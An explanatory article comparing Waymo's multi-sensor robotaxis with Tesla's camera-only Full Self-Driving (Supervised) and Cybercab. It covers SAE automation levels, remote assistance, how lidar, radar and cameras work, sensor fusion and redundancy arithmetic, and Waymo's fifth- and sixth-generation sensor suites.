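# Lidar, radar and cameras in robotaxis, and their safety record compared with camera-only driver assistance

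## How does a robotaxi differ from a driver-assistance feature?

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing vehicle designed to operate within set limits without a human driver. A supervised driver-assistance feature steers, brakes and accelerates an ordinary car while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. The carmaker Tesla sells an assistance feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has also run a robotaxi service since 2025.

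Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's cars use only cameras to sense their surroundings. A camera records a detailed flat image, and software has to infer distance from it. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, which produces a three-dimensional set of points. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure distance and relative speed.

### One trip, two cars

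Someone crossing Phoenix in a Waymo orders the car with an app and rides as a passenger, with nobody at the wheel. The passenger can read for the whole trip because the car's automated driving system steers, brakes, monitors the traffic and decides when to change lanes. If roadworks block a street, the car may find a way round unaided or send a question to a person in an operations centre. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo likened asking for this help to phoning a friend. If the car cannot go on, its own software has to bring it to a safe stop.

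In the Tesla, the same person sits in the driver's seat. Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* explains that the car's computer builds a model of the surroundings from images taken by cameras at the front, rear and sides. The car may get past the roadworks without trouble, but if it heads for the cones, the driver has to notice and brake or steer without waiting for an alarm. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is paying attention, and the car issues escalating warnings if not. Tesla says in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that this monitoring can miss an inattentive driver and that nobody should rely on it. The company tells owners that they are always responsible for operating the vehicle safely.

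Tesla's marketing has blurred this difference. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver with the fine print requiring that driver to watch the road, and points out that the people who most need the help may be the least able to supervise it. In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla renamed the feature Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026 after Germany called the old name misleading. Tesla still uses the name Full Self-Driving in the United States.

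A Waymo passenger has no driving duties, so the duties a driver would have pass to the company. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard whose terms the industry uses, includes dealing with the police and other authorities among the functions of running a driverless fleet. Courts and legislatures, rather than the standard, decide who pays after a crash. SAE International describes its categories as "technical rather than legal".

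### Levels 2, 3 and 4

The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a person could reasonably drive). The level depends on how the designers have divided the "dynamic driving task" between the person and the machine. SAE International uses this term for steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not for choosing the destination.

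A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver handles the rest and supervises the system throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 feature no matter how much people use it, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* notes about owners who rarely drive without it.

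At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. Level 3 cars are very rare, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund.

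Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 systems, which do not need a person ready to take over. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in the fallback, which is the response when something essential breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 system may hand the problem to a person, but a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself. SAE International uses this term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In one of the standard's examples, a city robotaxi suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. The definition also allows the car to stop in its lane, so "minimal risk" means the best stop available, which may still be dangerous on a fast road.

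Systems at Levels 1 to 4 each have an operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which they are designed to drive. A system's level is a poor guide to its technical ability unless the domain is also known. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International notes, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather would need far more technical ability. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor whether they are within their domain and prevent operation outside it, whereas at Level 2 the driver judges whether the feature suits the road. Waymo therefore decides where and when its cars drive themselves, while a Tesla owner decides many times a week whether to use driver assistance. This difference matters when comparing their crash rates.

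According to SAE International, a feature's level reflects what its manufacturer intends, so no test could establish it. The level therefore doesn't measure safety. A Level 2 feature that drives for a year without a mistake is still Level 2 if its manufacturer makes the driver responsible for supervising it. Likewise, a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver sits in it and intervenes.

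### Help from outside the car

Driverless cars still have people supporting them remotely, and the standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a car that has met a situation it cannot manage. The assistant might look through the cameras at an object in the lane, see that it is an empty bag, and tell the system to proceed, or might draw a new path around a construction site. The system still does the driving in both examples. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

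Waymo says that its remote agents advise its cars but do not drive them. In Waymo's reply to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned several companies about the practice, McNamara (2026) wrote that agents answer requests from the car, do not monitor particular cars, and give advice that the driving system can reject. The system resolves most requests itself before an agent has answered. About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for about 43 cars, far too few to drive the fleet remotely as a routine. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training.

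Tesla goes further, according to Steakley (2026), who wrote the company's reply to the same senator. As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators may drive a car out of a bad position, taking over at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. This is remote driving under SAE International's definition, but it does not by itself disqualify the service from Level 4. The standard includes the example of a Level 4 vehicle that parks itself after a failure and is then driven home remotely. A car that needed the remote driver to reach safety in the first place would be at Level 3.

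Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a company can say its system is always "in charge" of the driving task without denying that a human performs part of it. The definitions favour Waymo, since an agent who suggests a path is assisting, and SAE International uses almost exactly that example. But Koopman's underlying concern remains. If the agent misjudges the scene and the software accepts the advice, a human error has affected the driving, whatever the agent's job title. Outsiders do not know how often advice changes what a car does, because Waymo withheld the frequency of requests as a trade secret and Tesla's published reply gave no figure. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency" across the industry.

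Sometimes a robotaxi needs help from someone at the scene. During a shooting incident, a police officer climbed into the front seat of a Waymo and, while in contact with the company, switched off the driving system and drove the car into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the whole process took under three minutes, including nearly a minute to switch off the system and move the car. The officer could do this because the car had a steering wheel, which Tesla's newest robotaxi lacks.

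### From 2020 to the end of 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. According to IIHS, it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. Its main American rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and took its driverless cars off the road after a crash in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

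Tesla started instead with a driver-assistance feature for cars that people already owned. In 2021 it began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar, and in June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin. Tesla describes that service as fully autonomous from the start, whereas Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, describes the first rides as supervised, in a fleet of 10 to 12 Model Ys. Both descriptions can be correct because SAE International classifies a system's level of automation by its design intent. However, miles driven with a supervisor aboard are weaker evidence of how well the system drives on its own than miles driven without one.

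The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the number of Cybercabs as about 1,000, of which only "a small number" went into service that day.

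Waymo's operation is still much larger. Waymo counted more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. By September its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In February the company reported 3,000 cars, over 400,000 rides a week and over four million miles a week, but these figures are probably too low by now. State data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By October the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars, according to a press account cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf).

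Tesla announced on December 2, 2026 that its robotaxis had covered more than 10 million miles. Kothari notes that the company did not say whether this includes supervised rides or testing. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the unsupervised total at one million. Even if all ten million of Tesla's miles were driverless, Waymo's total, which stops five months before Tesla's, is 27 times as large. A crowd-sourced count puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. Cybercabs run in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start them in Miami on December 10.

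### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A Waymo has no human driver and uses several kinds of sensor, while a Tesla on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a human driver and uses only cameras. Comparing their safety records therefore doesn't isolate the effect of lidar, although people often use the comparison to settle arguments about it. The two differences are independent, and real systems exist in all four combinations. For instance, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 features, which require a human driver, but they use radar along with cameras.

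| | Cameras only | Cameras with radar, lidar or both |
|---|---|---|
| **A human driver supervises (Level 2)** | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Super Cruise, BlueCruise |
| **No human driver needed (Level 4 by design)** | Tesla Cybercab | Waymo; Cruise until 2023 |

The same car may soon operate both as a robotaxi and with driver assistance. Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its robotaxi fleet and inside that fleet's zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Under that plan, an owner could supervise the car on the way to work, and the car could use the same cameras to carry paying passengers without a driver in the afternoon.

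The crash record of a Level 2 feature always reflects both the system and the driver, so it is hard to judge the sensors from it. Suppose the cameras fail to pick out a stopped truck in low sun. If the driver brakes, there is no crash, and the failure doesn't appear in the crash statistics. If the driver has stopped paying attention after months of uneventful trips, there is a crash, and it reflects both the missed truck and the lapse in supervision. IIHS describes such lapses as a risk peculiar to partial automation, because supervising is monotonous, drivers have trouble staying attentive, and many come to trust the system too much.

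Comparing Waymo with the Cybercab, the two systems in the bottom row, removes the human driver as a factor and comes closer to a test of sensors. It doesn't isolate the sensors, because the companies also differ in their software, where they operate, which roads and weather they accept, and what their remote staff can do. Any of these differences could cause a gap in crash rates. Attributing the gap to lidar would require evidence about perception itself, such as tests that change only the sensors and keep the software and scene the same.

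## What does each sensor measure, and how are the measurements combined?

Lidar and radar send out a signal and measure its echo, so they work in the dark. A camera only collects the light that reaches it, but it records colour and lettering as well as shape.

### Lidar

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the formula for the distance d:

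d = ct/2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from a car 50 m away arrives after about 333 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of 0.2 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 3 cm.

The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a cloud of points. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) lists six commercial lidars, most of which reach about 150 m with an accuracy of 3 cm. Their points are roughly 0.1° to 0.4° apart horizontally and 1° to 2° apart vertically. At 100 m, a vertical gap of 2° is 3.5 m, so a pedestrian could stand between two rows of points without reflecting any pulses. A lidar's useful range for small objects can therefore be much shorter than its advertised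 range. Waymo, which designs its own lidars, says they have a range of more than 300 m.

Dark surfaces absorb much of the light and return a weak echo. The range of the commercial lidars falls to between 100 and 110 m on targets that reflect only 10% of the light. A mirror-like surface can send the pulse in another direction, so that no echo returns. Rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses, which weakens the echoes from real objects and adds false points from the droplets or flakes.

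A more powerful laser would reach further, but eye-safety rules limit its power. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the rules allow more power at 1,550 nanometres than at 850 to 950, but that most carmakers' suppliers have stayed near 905 because cheap silicon detectors work at that wavelength.

### Radar

A typical car radar transmits a series of "chirps", which are radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies grows with the distance of the object. Nissov and Alexis (2026), in *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation*, write this as

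d = cf/2S

where f is the frequency gap and S is the rate at which the chirp rises. The wider the band of frequencies in the chirp, the better the radar separates two objects at similar distances. The radar in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) can separate objects 0.2 m apart, which takes a band about 750 megahertz wide.

Radar also measures speed, using the Doppler effect. An approaching object compresses the reflected wave and raises its frequency, and a receding object lowers it. If the wavelength is λ and the shift in frequency is F, the speed towards or away from the radar is

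v = λF/2

Car radars work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. A car approaching at 10 m/s shifts the frequency by only about 5 kilohertz, so the radar detects the shift by comparing successive chirps. If the chirps are 50 microseconds apart, the car moves 0.5 mm between them. This shortens the wave's round trip by 1 mm, or about a quarter of a wavelength, which the radar measures as a change in phase.

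Phase repeats with every full wavelength, so a radar can measure speed unambiguously only up to a limit. With these chirps the limit is about 70 km/h, well below the closing speed of two cars meeting on a country road. Extra processing can raise the limit, but the RaDelft paper notes that this processing fails when two objects fall into the same cell of distance and speed.

The Doppler shift does not measure sideways movement. A pedestrian crossing at right angles to the radar's line of sight has a measured speed of zero, so software has to track the person's position over time to find the real speed. Radar also measures direction coarsely, because it compares the signals at separate antennas and a small sensor has room for only a few. Traditional car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row and cannot measure height (*RadarXFormer*, 2026). A bridge over the road and a stopped car under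 it can therefore produce much the same reading. If the software ignores stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges, it may also ignore the stopped car.

Newer "4D" or imaging radars measure height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed. Waymo says its imaging radar is better than traditional radar at detecting stopped and barely moving objects. But *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the points from such radars as sparse, uneven and usually less complete than those from lidar. Radio waves can also bounce off a second surface on the way back, so the radar reports a "ghost" object where there is nothing.

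Radar's main advantage is in bad weather. Its waves are much longer than the width of a fog droplet, so they mostly pass through fog. According to *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), the reflection from fog is almost negligible at 77 gigahertz. Wu and colleagues note that rain and snow can still affect radar.

### Cameras

A camera maps a three-dimensional scene onto a flat image. In the simplest model, a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z appears in the image at

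x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z

where f is now the focal length of the camera. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves x and y unchanged. An adult 1.8 m tall at 36 m therefore fills exactly as much of the image as a child 0.9 m tall at 18 m. No improvement in resolution removes this ambiguity, because the image does not contain the missing number.

Software can infer the distance in several ways. It can assume a size for a familiar object, as a person does when judging how far away a car is. It can also use two cameras side by side. A point appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the distance is

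Z = bf/s

where b is the spacing of the cameras and s is the difference between the two image positions, in pixels if f is in pixels too. The error grows with the square of the distance. Take cameras 30 cm apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A matching error of one pixel moves an object at 20 m by about 0.7 m, but it moves an object at 100 m by between 14 and 20 m.

A single moving camera can also provide the two viewpoints, one after the other. This method cannot give the scale of the scene unless another sensor measures how far the car has moved, and its basic form assumes that objects stand still. Modern systems use neural networks trained to combine such clues. These networks can estimate depth well in ordinary scenes, but the estimate is still an inference, and an object of unusual size or shape can make it wrong.

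Cameras have the longest stated range of Waymo's three types of sensor, at more than 500 m for details such as pedestrians and stop signs, but they are also the most easily impaired. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes how low sun shining into the lens can hide lane markings. Fog and spray also reduce contrast. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) scores the effect on cameras as 3 for light rain, 4 for heavy rain, and 5 for strong light, dense mist and dirt on the lens.

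The table compares the three sensors. Its entries for darkness, rain and fog follow the ratings in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measures directly** | Direction, brightness, colour | Distance, direction | Distance, speed towards or away, rough direction |
| **Darkness** | Medium performance | High | High |
| **Low sun** | Can blind it | Little effect | No effect |
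| **Rain** | Poor | Medium | High |
| **Fog** | Poor | Poor | High |
| **Snow** | Blurs the image | Scatters pulses, adds false points | Usually small effect |
| **Dirt or water on the sensor** | Hides part of the view | Weakens or blocks pulses | Weakens the signal |
| **Difficult objects** | Plain surfaces, unfamiliar sizes | Dark or mirror-like surfaces | Stationary objects, surfaces that cause ghosts |

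No sensor leads in every row. Radar has an advantage in fog, but it cannot replace lidar and cameras. In fog, it may detect something 80 m ahead, which gives the car a reason to slow down, without providing enough detail to identify it.

### From raw readings to a predicted path

Before software can combine readings, engineers must calibrate the sensors by establishing where each one sits and which way it points. If a camera points 1° away from its recorded direction, the software misplaces an object at 100 m by 1.75 m, about half the width of a lane. Heat, vibration and wear can shift a sensor after it leaves the factory, so Gammelli and colleagues recommend tracking small misalignments while the vehicle is running. These faults are hard to notice because two sensors can each work perfectly but give different positions for the same object.

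The readings also have to refer to the same moment. Cameras may record a few dozen images a second, while lidar and radar work at their own rates, and every signal takes time to process. If a radar reading arrives 30 milliseconds after it was taken, a car approaching at 30 m/s has moved 0.9 m in the meantime. The software should therefore use the time when each reading was taken instead of when it arrived. It keeps a short history of its estimates, inserts a late reading where it belongs, and recalculates the estimates that follow.

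Software then searches the data for objects, a step called detection. A neural network may draw a three-dimensional box around a group of lidar points and label it "cyclist", with a confidence score. Every detector needs a threshold below which it ignores a signal. Lowering it reveals more real objects but also produces more false detections. Radars often apply a threshold early. Wu and colleagues point out that this removes weak echoes before later software can use them, including some that another sensor might have confirmed.

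The software then has to match new detections with the objects it is already tracking. It predicts where each object should be and rejects detections too far from that prediction. If the prediction is 50 m and the expected error is 2 m, a detection at 53 m is a plausible match, but one at 60 m is rejected because it is off by five times the expected error. The software chooses the combination of plausible pairs that fits best overall. It can swap the identities of two pedestrians when they cross paths, so some systems keep several possible matches open for a moment or compare the colour of clothing.

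Tracking links the matched detections over time. The classic method is the Kalman filter, which predicts each object's position from its estimated speed and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. If an object disappears behind a truck, the tracker keeps predicting its position, with increasing uncertainty. In an example from Waymo (2021), a car disappears from view while overtaking a truck on a freeway, and Waymo's system takes the hidden car into account before changing lanes.

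Trackers often wait for several detections before they accept a new object, because a single detection may be false. At ten scans a second, a tracker that waits for the third detection accepts the object 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

Prediction extends each track into the future. The simplest method assumes constant speed and direction, and more advanced ones add a neural network that accounts for the road layout and the behaviour of nearby road users. Errors from earlier steps grow during prediction. If a cyclist's estimated speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is wrong by 1.5 m after three seconds. Radar is therefore useful even where lidar already gives an accurate position, because it measures speed directly.

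### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Wei and colleagues define three types of sensor fusion by the order in which a system extracts features (useful patterns that a neural network has learned to detect), produces an output such as a list of objects, and combines the sensor data.

| Type | Order of operations | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Combine raw data, extract features, produce output | Keeps all the information | Needs very exact calibration and timing |
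| **Intermediate** | Extract features from each sensor, combine them, produce output | Keeps much of the detail and tolerates small misalignments | Hard to trace an error to one sensor |
| **Late** | Extract features and produce output for each sensor, then combine the outputs | Modular, and can keep working if a sensor fails | Weak evidence may already be gone |

A system uses early fusion if it draws radar points onto a camera image before looking for objects. Because traditional radar doesn't measure height, some of these systems stretch each point into a vertical line and let the neural network learn how tall the line should be. A system uses late fusion if it finds cars separately in the camera and lidar data and then compares the two lists.

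The choice between late and intermediate fusion can affect whether a faint object is detected. A pedestrian in dark clothes might produce only a few weak lidar points and a dim shape in the camera image. If neither signal passes its own detector's threshold, late fusion has nothing to combine, whereas intermediate fusion can add the two signals before making a decision. However, late fusion copes better with a broken sensor, as *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes, because the other detector still works.

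Real systems can combine types of fusion. Gammelli and colleagues suggest using intermediate fusion as the main method within a vehicle and keeping early fusion where safety requires it, such as for emergency braking based on raw radar data. Wei and colleagues call intermediate fusion the most widely used approach today.

### Merging cameras and lidar in a bird's-eye view

Intermediate fusion needs a common format because camera images and lidar point clouds are structured differently. In *BEVFusion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain that converting one into the other loses information. Two neighbouring points in an image can be far apart in the real world, so projecting lidar onto the image distorts the geometry. Attaching camera features to lidar points loses camera data instead. With a lidar that scans 32 rows, fewer than 5% of the camera features coincide with a lidar point, and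 the rest are discarded.

Their solution is to convert both into a map of the area around the car, seen from above. The method works as follows:

1. One neural network extracts features from the camera images and another extracts them from the lidar points.
2. For each camera feature, the software estimates how likely it is to lie at each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 m.
3. It copies the feature to all of these distances along the camera's line of sight and weights each copy by its probability.
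4. It divides the ground into squares, for example 0.4 m wide, and adds up all the camera features that fall in each square.
5. It flattens the lidar features onto the same grid and places them next to the camera features.
6. A further network processes the combined grid, correcting small misalignments, and its output goes to separate parts that find objects or mark out the road surface.

Step 2 lets each camera feature be assigned to several possible distances instead of one. If a feature belongs to a cyclist, the network might give a probability of 60% to 20 m, 30% to 20.5 m and 10% to the distance of a wall much further back. The lidar points at 20 m then help the last network locate the cyclist. But if the depth estimate is badly wrong, the camera features land many squares away from the lidar points. The last network corrects only local misalignments, so it may treat them as two different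 objects.

Six cameras produce about two million weighted copies for every set of images. Adding them up originally took more than half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 m. Liu and colleagues cut this to 12 milliseconds by calculating the positions of the copies in advance and reorganising the addition. Calculating the positions in advance requires the cameras to stay exactly where they were at calibration.

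Radar data can be added to the same grid. A camera-only system can also use the grid, but it has no lidar points to check its estimated distances against.

### Combining two distances

Suppose radar places an object at 48 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a camera places it at 52 m with a standard deviation of 4 m. The standard deviation describes the typical size of the error. A simple average would give 50 m, but that treats the two measurements as equally reliable. Inverse-variance weighting instead weights each measurement by one divided by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The radar gets a weight of 1 and the camera a weight of 1/16:

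combined distance = (48 × 1 + 52 × 1/16) / (1 + 1/16) ≈ 48.2 m

combined standard deviation = √(1 / (1 + 1/16)) ≈ 0.97 m

The combined distance estimate is more precise than either sensor's alone, but only slightly more precise than the radar's. The camera contributes much more to the sideways position. If the radar's direction is uncertain by 2° and the camera's by 0.1°, their sideways errors at 50 m are about 1.7 m and 9 cm. Together, the two sensors measure both distance and sideways position well, which neither can do alone.

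The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, that the stated uncertainties are correct, and that both sensors measured the same object. When these assumptions fail, the result is wrong without any warning. If the software mistakenly counted the same radar reading twice, the formula would reduce the standard deviation from 1 m to 0.71 m, even though the repeated reading adds no information. Gammelli and colleagues describe more cautious formulas for cases where the correlation between the errors is unknown. These give up some precision to avoid understating the uncertainty.

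### When both sensors miss the same object

Engineers also combine sensors for redundancy, so that one can detect what another misses. Suppose two sensors each miss 2% of objects. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

If two sensors each miss 2% of objects independently, each misses 200 objects in 10,000, but both miss the same object only 4 times. If a shared cause, such as thick fog, hides 0.5% of objects from both sensors, they both miss those 50 objects and about 2 more by coincidence. The total of about 52 is 13 times the first figure, even though each sensor still misses 2% overall. Testing the sensors separately would give the same results in both cases.

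Improving one sensor may barely help. If engineers halved the camera's other misses but not those caused by fog, the pair would still miss at least 50 objects. To get below 50, they would have to remove the shared cause or add a sensor that it does not affect. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, which is the best argument for using radar alongside them.

Weather is only one possible cause of several sensors being impaired at once. Sensors may also depend on the same clock or power supply, vibrate on the same mount, or be covered by the same splash of mud. Software can be a shared cause too, since everything after fusion depends on one program. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined types. They found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions focus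 mainly on weather and cover the other types poorly. Much less is therefore known about how often such faults disable several sensors at once than about how each sensor performs in rain.

Independence also makes safety easier to test. Researchers from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, calculated in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that proving the safety of a complete sensing system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. If two subsystems fail independently, showing that each fails at most about once in 32,000 hours is enough to establish a joint failure rate of one in a billion hours.

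According to the paper, fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they tend to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report objects that are not there. This is only partly convincing, because fog not only creates false lidar points but also weakens the echoes from real objects, so the lidar can miss the same car as the camera.

Experiments also give reason for caution. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) describes neural networks trained to classify small images, with varied designs, training data and starting values. Even the most different networks tended to make mistakes on the same images. The correlation between their errors was close to 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always fail together. If two sensors each missed 2% of objects and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both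 would miss the same object about 1.2% of the time.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for a camera and a radar, because the networks all received the same images. When the researchers imitated different sensors by giving each network a different view of three-dimensional digits, the correlation fell, but the group still did worse than independent networks would have. Handwritten digits are very different from road traffic, so the numbers do not apply to cars, but the experiments do show that developing systems separately does not guarantee independent errors.

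### When the sensors disagree

The redundancy calculation assumed that the car accepts an object if either sensor detects it. This rule reduces misses but adds up the false alarms. Suppose each sensor also reports a false object on 1% of empty stretches of road. If the errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for accepting an object | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
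| One sensor alone | 2% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.12% | 0.03% |

A false alarm can make a car brake hard for nothing and be hit from behind. With two sensors, designers have to trade false alarms against missed obstacles. A third sensor can reduce both, if its errors are also independent. If fog blinds the camera and the lidar together, the "two of three" rule fails, because the two blinded sensors outvote the radar.

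A disagreement about distance can be just as dangerous. In the earlier example, the two measurements differed by 4 m, which is about what we would expect given their uncertainties. If the camera had reported 70 m instead, inverse-variance weighting would give 49.3 m, again with a standard deviation of 0.97 m, because the formula's standard deviation does not depend on how far apart the measurements are. But a difference of 22 m is more than five times the expected error, so most likely one sensor is wrong or the two have measured different vehicles. The software should test for this before combining the measurements.

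The kind of test that rejects implausible matches in tracking can also reject such a measurement, but it may reject a correct one instead. If a track began with a radar ghost, the correct camera reading looks like the outlier. The test can also reject a correct reading when a car ahead brakes much harder than the tracker predicted.

A better response is to account for the conditions that usually degrade each sensor. Gammelli and colleagues describe a rainstorm in which a camera's readings repeatedly fail the test while the radar's remain normal. The system increases the camera's stated uncertainty, relies more on the radar, and restores the camera's weight when the rain stops. For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues recorded radar, lidar and camera data in artificial rain and fog, by day and at night, and developed a method that identifies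 which part of a sensor's data has deteriorated and how badly. Such monitoring is necessary because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, fusion that compensates for a bad sensor does not by itself reveal which sensor is bad.

Conflicting sensor readings are sometimes informative. Waymo describes cases in which a camera detects a stop sign and lidar data helps show that it is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. The software still cannot ignore every stop sign on a bus, because American school buses carry real ones.

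A system with learned intermediate fusion may have no explicit rule for such cases. The network learns from examples how much to rely on each sensor. Engineers can prepare it for failures by withholding one sensor's data during part of training, but it is hard to predict how the network will respond to a combination of faults it has never encountered. Gammelli and colleagues therefore advise engineers to check whether a network's confidence scores match its actual error rate before other software relies on them.

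## How did Waymo and Cruise build their sensor systems?

Waymo and Cruise both combined cameras, lidar and radar, but in different proportions. Nearly three-quarters of the sensors on Waymo's Jaguars are cameras, while half of those on Cruise's Chevrolet Bolt were radars. Waymo has since cut its total from 40 sensors to 23.

### Waymo's fifth generation

Waymo introduced its fifth-generation hardware in 2020 on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV. Each Jaguar carries 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Jaguars still made up most of Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 vehicles in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026).

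One lidar on the roof scans the full circle around the car. Four short-range lidars and six cameras sit lower, at waist height according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The car's body blocks a roof sensor's view of the ground nearest the car, so a child crouching by the bumper might be visible only to these lower sensors. Additional "peripheral" cameras can see past a truck ahead, which helps the software judge whether it is safe to overtake.

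Waymo (2020) says it placed the sensors so that none blocks another's view, and fitted wipers and nozzles to clear rain and bird droppings. The radars' fields of view overlap one another and those of the cameras and lidars.

The sensors have different ranges, so the data available about an object changes as the car approaches it. In 2021 Waymo gave the example of a truck on a freeway that detects slowing traffic with cameras and radar, begins to brake, and refines its response once detailed lidar data becomes available. If the cameras reach 500 m and the lidar 300 m, a vehicle travelling at 105 km/h has to rely on cameras and radar alone for about seven seconds while it covers the 200 m difference.

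### From 40 sensors to 23

Waymo unveiled its sixth-generation sensor system in August 2024, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* puts the reduction in sensors from the previous generation at 42%. Waymo says the new set costs much less, has better resolution and range, and provides overlapping views all around the car, up to 500 m away. Not every sensor reaches that far.

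Most of the reduction comes from the cameras. Their new imagers have 17 megapixels, and Waymo says it needs fewer of them than it would with 5- or 8-megapixel ones. If all 13 cameras have the new imager, they record about 221 million pixels in total. Twenty-nine cameras of 5 to 8 megapixels would record between 145 and 232 million, so the sixth generation may lose little detail. However, with only 13 cameras, losing one to a fault or mud probably removes a larger part of the view. Waymo relies on lidar and radar to fill such gaps, but has given no figures for how well the car perceives its surroundings when one camera isn't working.

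Waymo also redesigned the lidar to detect objects through heavy spray on freeways and to avoid distorted points near highly reflective signs. New radar software improves performance in rain and snow. Each sensor has some protection against dirt and ice, and Waymo can fit different cleaning equipment for colder cities. Microphones around the roof dome pick up the sounds of sirens and railway crossings, and the software can often work out which way a siren is moving before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

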